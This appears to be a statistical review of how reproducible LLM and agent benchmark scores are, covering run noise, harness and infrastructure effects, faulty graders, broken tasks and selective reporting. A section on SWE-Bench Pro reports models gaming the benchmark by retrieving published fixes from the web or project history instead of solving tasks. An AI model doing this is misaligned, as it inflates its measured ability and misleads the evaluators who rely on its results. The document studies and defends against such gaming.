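With an ICC of 0.74 and five runs, the design effect is about 4, so pooled intervals should be about half as wide as needed for new problems. Zhou and colleagues compared pooled intervals with intervals from resampling the problems and found that the pooled intervals were too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for the median model. For the fixed set of 99 problems, they were too wide by a factor of 1.96. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and its pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

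Wider intervals make many rankings uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compared models with adjacent ranks on their leaderboard, resampling the same problems for both models in each pair. They could not distinguish the two models at the 95% level in 12 of the 15 pairs.

More runs would not have made the interval for new problems much narrower. As R grows, the variance falls from (B + W)/N towards B/N, so even infinitely many runs would reduce it only by a factor of 1/ICC. Compared with one run, that would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most run noise. The only way to make the interval much narrower is to add problems.

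New problems can be expensive, though, because somebody has to write and verify them. With a fixed budget, the best number of runs is

R = √( (W / B) × (cost of a new problem / cost of one answer) )

On this benchmark, W/B was about 0.28, so repeating runs is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason to repeat a benchmark is to estimate B and W, which is impossible with a single run. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs. That seems sensible for a small benchmark like theirs, but they tested only one benchmark, at one fairly low temperature, and each model had to produce its program in a single answer. Their percentages may not apply to agents.

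### Comparing two models on the same items

Wang (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that run noise was usually larger than item noise, so averaging over runs could greatly improve the comparison.

The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to the score of one model, while Wang's finding is about the difference between two. When two models answer the same items, a hard set lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The run noise doesn't cancel, because each model has its own luck. For one run of each model, A and B, the variance of the difference is

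Var(difference) = [ Var(pᴬ − pᴮ) + Wᴬ + Wᴮ ] / N

Here pᴬ and pᴮ are the two models' probabilities of solving an item. The first term is the item noise that remains after the subtraction. It is small if the same items are hard for both models, but the within-item variances add.

Zhou and colleagues' own figures illustrate this. GPT-4.1 had an item variance of 0.188 and a within-item variance of 0.055, and GPT-4.1-mini had 0.203 and 0.041. For each model separately, then, item noise was much larger than run noise. For the difference between them, the run noise adds up to 0.096. The item noise depends on the correlation between the two models' solving probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues don't report:

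| Correlation between solving probabilities | Item noise in the difference | Run noise in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.391 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.096 |
| 0.76 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.096 |

Run noise is larger than item noise when the correlation is above about 0.76. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The similarity is greatest between versions of one model. In a SWE-bench Verified experiment comparing two training runs from the same starting point, the standard error from item noise was about a sixth of the standard error from run noise.

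Temperature is another reason for the difference. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, and Wang found that run noise tends to dominate at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, which tests how well models predict what programs do, item noise was larger than run noise at a temperature of 0.2 but smaller at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. On short tasks like these, a model gives the same answer more often across runs at lower temperatures, so more of the variance comes from the choice of items.

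Comparing models item by item and averaging over runs can make a large practical difference. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates how large a gap must be to count as significant:

| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| One run each, ignoring that the items are the same | 11 points |
| One run each, compared item by item | 8 points |
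| Many runs each, compared item by item | 2 to 4 points |

Repeating benchmark runs is therefore a poor way to estimate how well one model would do on new problems, but it often works well for finding out which of two similar models is better.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to compare two agents on SWE-bench Verified. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. Their calculation includes only run noise, so it applies only to those 500 tasks. Wang warns against overlooking this limit and criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for publishing confidence intervals based on run noise alone.

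### Intraclass correlations for software agents

The formula can also be used backwards, to estimate the ICC from published run totals. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent averaged 31.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Since all the runs used the same 500 tasks, their variance estimates W/N:

- within-item variance: W = 500 × 0.01² = 0.05
- total single-run variance: B + W = 0.314 × 0.686 ≈ 0.215
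- item variance: B ≈ 0.215 − 0.05 = 0.165
- ICC ≈ 0.165 / 0.215 ≈ 0.77

The binomial standard error is 2.1 points, about twice the actual standard deviation between runs. About 77% of the single-run variance comes from the choice of tasks and 23% from run noise.

The uncertainty in the ten-run average depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Purpose or method | Standard error of the ten-run average |
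|---|---|
| Performance on these 500 tasks | 0.3 points |
| Performance on new tasks of the same kind | 1.8 points |
| Binomial formula applied to all 5,000 attempts | 0.7 points |

After ten runs, the evaluator knows the score on these tasks very precisely, but knows little more about new tasks than after one run, when the standard error was 2.1.

An ICC of 0.77 is close to Zhou and colleagues' median but high for these agents. Across all twelve combinations, the ICC ranges from 0.07 to 0.82, with a median of about 0.5, so about half the variance of a typical run would be run noise. That median matches a model that Wang found to fit many benchmarks, in which the solving probabilities follow a U-shaped Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution. Under that distribution, B and W are always equal, so the ICC is exactly 0.5. It makes sense that agents would have more run noise than models that write one short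 program, since an agent's task has many more steps at which two runs can diverge.

The individual ICC values are rough, because ten run totals contain little information about a standard deviation. If the estimated standard deviation is 1.0, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8, so the ICC for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest of the twelve values, 0.07, is implausible because it would mean that Qwen3-32B had almost the same chance of solving every task.

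Results for individual items give much better estimates of run noise than run totals do. Wang simulated five runs of a benchmark with 100 items, each with a 50% chance of success. The estimate from the run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual results. Evaluators should therefore publish the result of every attempt on every item, not just the score of each run.

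Bjarnason and colleagues report how many tasks an agent would solve at least once, or every time, in five attempts. If the probability of solving a task follows a beta distribution across tasks, these figures give a second estimate of the ICC. For the model Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the estimate is about 0.7, compared with 0.74 from the run totals. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, it is about 0.6, compared with 0.50. The two methods agree reasonably well, considering how rough the run totals are.

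### When a whole run shifts

All these calculations assume that the items in a run succeed or fail independently. If something affects many items at once, such as a broken tool or an unannounced change to the model, the run's score shifts up or down, and adding items doesn't average the shift away.

LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks and the average score was 69.4%, which gives a binomial standard error of 4.7 points. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs on a fixed set can't exceed 4.7, and it reaches 4.7 only if every task has the same chance of success. The measured standard deviation was 5.4. Chance could explain the excess over 4.7, but tasks normally differ in difficulty, which lowers the expected standard deviation. With an ICC of 0.5, it would be 3.3, and 23 runs would almost never produce 5.4 by chance. Something probably affected many tasks together in some of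 the runs, although it can't be identified from the published totals.

The ARC-AGI-3 runs show no sign of such shifts. If we treat the median game's standard deviation of 18.8 as typical, the overall score across 20 independent games should have a standard deviation of about 4.2. The measured value was 4.0.

Zhou and colleagues looked for shifts in their own data by averaging each run's scores over models and comparing the five runs. With the detailed prompt, the averages were within 0.8 points of one another. But they had submitted all five runs of each model and prompt in a single batch job, so they couldn't have detected a change from one day to the next. They suggest recording the time of each request, or mixing requests from different runs, so that evaluators can test whether the runs are independent.

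## Changing the harness, the infrastructure or the grader

Only chance differed between the repeated runs described so far. A second team that repeats a benchmark usually uses different computers, and often a different harness or grader. Any of these can change the score more than chance does.

### Memory limits

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's system guaranteed each attempt that amount but killed any attempt that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let attempts exceed it briefly.

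The engineers then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, in the same harness, under six resource settings. The table shows three of them.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Up about 2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

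Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing it further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. With plenty of memory, the agent could use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

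A memory limit can favour one AI model over another. In a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install the standard Python data-science packages and, if the limit is tight, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory, and the score rose by 1.54 points. One run per setting could not have detected this. If the within-item variance is 0.1, the standard deviation of the difference is 3.0 points between two single runs and 0.9 points between two ten-run averages. So the 1.54-point rise is suggestive but not conclusive by itself, although the score did rise steadily with memory.

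Anthropic also saw pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

### One model in several harnesses

Changing the harness can have a much larger effect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified in nano-agent but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The standard deviations between runs were 1.1 and 1.5 points, so run noise can't explain the gap, and item noise can't either because the 500 tasks were the same. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, scored 3 points higher there than in nano-agent. Devstral-2's lead over it therefore fell from 32 points in nano-agent to almost nothing in R2E-Gym.

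Many harness comparisons are hard to interpret because they use single runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 customer-service tasks in which changing one harness setting moved a model's score by 27 points. But when the experimenters reran another model with nothing changed, its score went from 73% to 87%.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effects of swapping the harness or the model with the variation between identical reruns. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three popular coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun with nothing changed typically altered 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also altered 13%, while swapping the model altered 26%.

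Some algebra shows what the matching figures mean. If a model solves an item with probability p in one harness and q in another, the probability that the two outcomes differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are run noise, which is also present in a rerun. Only the last term comes from the harness. Since harness swaps changed no more outcomes than reruns did, that term must usually have been small, so the harness had little influence on which tasks a model tended to solve.

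However, this measure barely registers small overall shifts, because it rises with the square of the shift. A harness that lowered the chance of success by 5 points on every task would raise the share of altered outcomes by only a quarter of a point. To detect such a shift, an evaluator has to compare scores on many tasks. Liu and Han did this for four models on 445 easier tasks. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

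Qwen3.8-27B was an exception. On the easier tasks, it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was another exception, scoring 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A harness effect measured on one model therefore may not hold for another.

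*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent reversal between two leading models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In a simpler harness called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each figure comes from one scored run. Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands is smaller than the binomial standard error of the difference, so it could easily be luck. GPT's lead of 19 tasks in PI is more than three standard errors. The results are good evidence that the gap between the models depends on the harness, but they don't prove that Claude is ahead in OpenHands. The gap may depend on the harness partly because PI puts no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT set its own time limits on most commands.

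Other experiments found moderate differences. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose harnesses on 350 software problems, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three coding harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The table compares the results for individual models.

| Model and benchmark | Harnesses | Runs per harness | Lowest and highest score | Source |
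|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 10 | 34.9 and 63.5 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 2 | 81.8 and 83.6 | Liu and Han |
| GLM 5.1, Claw-SWE-Bench | 7 | 3 | 62.9 and 73.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench Pro | 3 | 1 | 38.0 and 46.0 | Vats and Golev |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | 1 | 30.2 and 57.1 | Li and colleagues |

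Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Differences between models accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, and differences between harnesses accounted for 12%. Another 12% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that some harnesses suited some models better than others. The remaining 18% was variation between runs.

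The interaction share is probably too high, because run-to-run noise also makes some pairs of model and harness look better or worse than they are. The run-to-run share is 18% and has 50 degrees of freedom (independent comparisons), while the interaction has 16, so noise alone would produce an interaction share of about 18% × 16/50 ≈ 6%. About half of the reported interaction could therefore be noise. By the same calculation, noise accounts for only about 1.4 percentage points of the harnesses' own 12%.

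Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a Bayesian model to results from nine agent benchmarks to estimate how strongly AI models' results in one harness correlate with the same models' results in another. The correlation ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one that involves reproducing scientific results. The low figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) because the web-browsing data covered only two harnesses. Adding tasks would hardly make the model rankings more reliable, since it doesn't average out differences between harnesses, just as repeating runs doesn't average out item noise.

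### Tolerable variation or a different test

An evaluator who wants to check a score from another harness can treat the difference between harnesses as heterogeneity and include it in φ, which widens the range of acceptable scores. The alternative is to treat the second harness as a different test and not compare the scores.

The choice of φ depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model scores 70% in a particular harness, a repeat should use that harness, and φ should be close to zero. If the claim is that the model would score about 70% in any competent harness, φ should reflect how much scores differ between competent harnesses. For GLM 5.1 in the seven harnesses that Zheng and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between harnesses was 3.4 points, which would be a reasonable first guess for φ. That guess would be too small for Qwen 3.6-flash, which scored 62.8% in one of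 those harnesses and 38.5% in another. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that their benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and harness very reliably, with reliability coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99, but the coefficients for ranking the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

Some differences are too large for any sensible φ to explain. Zheng and colleagues connected GLM 5.1 and the OpenClaw harness to their benchmark with two different adapters. The system solved 19.3% of the problems with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches were too badly formed to be applied to the code, compared with under 1.5% with the full adapter. Among the patches that could be applied, the success rates were about 62% with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one, so the minimal adapter's low score was mostly due to badly formed patches.

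Many of the differences between the medical harnesses also arise because some runs fail to deliver an answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often each harness produced an answer on two kinds of task, and how well it scored on the questions that every harness answered. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on those common questions differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the percentage of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. Evaluators should report the two figures separately, because a model that gives wrong answers has a different problem from one that runs out of time.

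Changing the harness can also change the tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports that the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points on questions that require research. But the baseline harness had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools could account for some of the gap. The gap was 14 points before Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, which had mainly hurt the two better harnesses.

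A workable rule is that two harnesses count as the same test, even if their tools differ, when the model can get the same information, has enough resources to do the same things, and can deliver its answer to the grader. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent offered only a command line while the other two harnesses had special tools for reading and editing files, yet a model mostly edited the same files in all three. Limits on time or response length are harder to classify because they are part of the product for a customer choosing a coding agent but interfere with measuring the model.

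Evaluators can also test whether a difference in setup matters. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the hard memory limit so that scores at the two are within noise of each other. This is sensible, but in a small, noisy experiment almost any two settings would be within noise. Liu and Han used a stricter standard, counting two harnesses as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference was inside a chosen margin. On the 445 easier tasks, eight of twelve comparisons met this standard with a margin of 5 points, but only two did with a margin of 2.

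Harnesses with equivalent scores can still differ in other ways, such as token use. Vats and Golev found that Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in one harness and 50% in another, but the second used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task. That difference in token use is acceptable when checking a claim about the success rate, but not when checking a claim about cost.

### Faults that repeat

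The score can also change when only the grading does. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, using a language model as the grader. When they stopped showing the grader a record of the system's internal checks, some grades changed even though the answers were identical. On a correctness scale from 0 to 2, the system scored 0.06 higher than a simpler one when the grader saw such records, and 0.01 lower in a separate regrading based on the answers alone. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so an evaluator could have declared either system the winner by choosing the grading method.

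Repeating a run can expose an inconsistent grader, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. A score is reproducible if repeats give about the same result, and valid if it measures the ability people take it to measure. Vaghasiya and colleagues checked validity by having three experts review 496 attempts from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 attempts (18.5%).

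| Benchmark | Attempts reviewed | Wrong verdicts, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 30.5% |

Language models grade MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, while BFCL v4 and τ²-Bench rely mainly on fixed rules. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancelled some flights and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that wrongly included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human instead. The grader passed this because it checked for the expected database state, which was no change. The grader made 11 errors in τ²-Bench, failing eight good attempts and passing three bad ones, so the official score was five tasks, or about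 4.5 points, too low.

Faulty tasks can make a benchmark look more reproducible. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, a model will fail it in every run, so the task adds no run noise. Replacing it with a fair task that the model solves half the time would make the benchmark more valid but its scores less stable.

Faulty tasks can be very common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had previously recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken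 and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since the reviewers only looked at tasks the filter had flagged.

The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. Some instructions leave out requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

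The best models nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of these passes. A model could also pass an unfair test by finding the fix the original programmers published, because the tests were written to match it.

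Jain, who works at the coding tool company Cursor, found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that models often look up the fix. Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's version history. Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again.

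| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | Score with access to published fixes | Score with access restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. For Opus 4.8, the retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the published fix. Copying therefore inflated the score much less than the share of attempts that copied an answer would suggest.

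Liu and Han saw the same behaviour in early runs with internet access. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The rate evidently depends on the setup as well as the model, and Jain notes that models tried it more often when told to keep working without stopping. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked access at the network level.

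Jain calls Composer's original score "real in the narrow sense that the harness produced it". Repeated runs in the same open harness would probably have reproduced it. The problem showed up only when the harness changed. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the change also reversed a ranking. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with open access, but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% without that access.

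## Scores reported by developers and scores obtained by others

Developers usually publish a model's benchmark scores on the day they release it. If an outside organisation later runs the same benchmark on that model, the two scores form a pair, much like an original study and its repeat. Such pairs are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party.

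### Close agreement on a science test

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own tests.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
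| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each gap by its standard error, found none of them significant, and concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. But this test would miss overstatements smaller than about 4 to 6 points. The standard errors are only slightly below the binomial values for 198 questions, so they are mostly item noise. A test based on run noise would be stricter.

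The gaps are more informative when considered together. Mistral's score came from a third party, but developers reported the other seven, and six of those seven are higher than Epoch AI's. The average gap for the seven is 1.1 points, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Developers may have inflated their scores slightly, or Epoch AI's setup may lower every model's score by about a point. We can't tell which explanation is right from these eight pairs because they all share one outside evaluator.

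### Larger gaps on agent and mathematics tests

Some other benchmarks have much larger gaps.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | 62.7 | Harness and reasoning effort |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench Verified | 62.4 | 33.6 | Probably the harness |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32 | 11 | Possibly the harness, computing power and problem set |
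| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25 | About 10 | Model version, computing power, problem set and possibly the harness |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 74 | Probably the prompt, harness and token budget |

The cause is clearest for GPT-6 Astra, because the benchmark's creators tested it in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the "high" effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. ARC Prize therefore reproduced OpenAI's score, but only in the harness that kept the model's reasoning.

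OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Sol also does better with retained reasoning. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a score of 38.3 for Sol in a simple harness that retains reasoning, though on the public games rather than the semi-private ones.

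OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the released version the following April and obtained a score 15 points lower, which matched a lower score also included in OpenAI's December results. At least three things had changed between the two tests. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and used less computing power. Epoch AI also used 290 problems, against 180 in an earlier version of the benchmark, and suspected that OpenAI had a stronger harness. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the gap is about four standard errors even with item noise included. Nobody has published the runs needed to tell how much each of the other causes contributed.

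o3-mini has a similar pair of scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI got 32% when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, and that Epoch AI got 11% in its own harness.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the developer's figure as 80.6%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79% under the same CAISI conditions and 80.8% in DeepSeek's comparison. CAISI's standard error for DeepSeek is 2.8 points, so chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

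OpenAI reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 62.4% for its open model gpt-oss-120b, while Vals AI, a company that tests models, got 33.6% with mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI found that changing the harness changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The 29-point gap for gpt-oss-120b is larger, but Devstral-2's score differed by about as much between two harnesses. Evaluators of an open model also have to choose a server, and Epoch AI found servers that cut answers short or ignored the requested reasoning effort.

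The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the developer's own prompt for mathematics problems, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### The missing 23 problems

When OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini, it stated that all its SWE-bench Verified runs used a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 problems, the ones it had validated on its own infrastructure. It reported 69.1% for o3, or about 330 of the 477. The model's score on all 500 could be from 65.9% to 70.5%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved. If it would have solved half of them, the published score is 0.9 points higher than its score on all 500 would have been.

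Other evaluators have also dropped problems that they couldn't run reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems, and that Anthropic left out 11 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but later used all 500. Removing Epoch AI's 16 problems changes GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Omitting problems therefore causes little disagreement between scores, and an outsider can eliminate that disagreement by scoring the same subset, provided the developer lists the problems.

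### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer who runs a benchmark several times and publishes the best score will overstate the model's average, even if every run was sound. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected overstatement depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation of their scores.

| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best run, in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 1.5 points |
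|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points |

Reporting only the best of several candidate versions inflates a system's score, and the first few candidates each add the most. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two equally good systems, but took the best score from more candidate versions for one than for the other. That system's score was too high by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. A standard deviation of about 1.8 points among the candidates' scores would produce both figures.

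Publishing only the best of several runs biases a benchmark score in the same way that selecting significant results biases what journals publish, so Zhao and Wen's one-sided check on the ratio of repeat to original applies here as well. Suppose a developer publishes the best of ten runs and an outsider assumes the score came from a single ordinary run. Both use the same harness, with the same known run noise. The table shows how often each check would flag the score at the 0.05 level.

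| Outsider's runs | Two-sided check | One-sided check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 21% | 37% |

Even the better check usually misses the selection. Disclosure would work much better. If the developer says the score is the best of ten runs, the outsider can correct it by subtracting 1.54 standard deviations. The corrected score has an uncertainty of 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for a single run and 0.32 for a ten-run average.

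Developers can also choose which setting's score to report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores are "the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort settings in the more favourable harness, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the score at the lower "high" setting.

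OpenAI changed several other figures within hours of the launch, and not always in Astra's favour. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. Some changes were larger, such as the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI's post now gives 87.8% again. Most scores in that comparison are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test of 41 problems, so the initial drop of almost ten points probably came from only four problems.

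Selection among different versions of a model is harder to correct for, because the versions are related. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses as its reference case the 27 variants of Llama 4 that Meta tested privately before a release. Choosing the best of the 27 would gain about two standard deviations if their scores varied independently, but almost nothing if their scores were nearly identical on any set of items. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate.

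Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested or how correlated those variants were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants the developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being significant. They examined 394 leads between adjacent entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. All but three were too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. One of those three would no longer be significant if the developer had tested three or more.

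The choice of benchmarks also affects how a model compares with others, and repeating the published runs can't reveal that effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own set of benchmarks in advance and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The overall comparisons differed even though the two scores on GPQA Diamond nearly matched, with DeepSeek reporting 90.1% and CAISI getting 90%.

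### Why ten runs by one developer count for little

A developer can avoid selection by publishing the average of all its runs. This average still contains any error that the runs share. Suppose harnesses differ in their effect on the score with a standard deviation h of 2 points, and the run noise s is 1 point. A single run by an independent evaluator with a different harness has variance

h² + s² = 4 + 1 = 5

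The developer's average of ten runs in one harness has variance

h² + s²/10 = 4 + 0.1 = 4.1

The ten runs therefore carry as much information about the score across harnesses as 5/4.1 ≈ 1.2 independent evaluations. For n runs, the effective number is

(h² + s²) / (h² + s²/n)

It would rise only to 1.25 with infinitely many runs. Two outsiders who each run the benchmark once in separate harnesses provide more information than any number of repeats by the developer.

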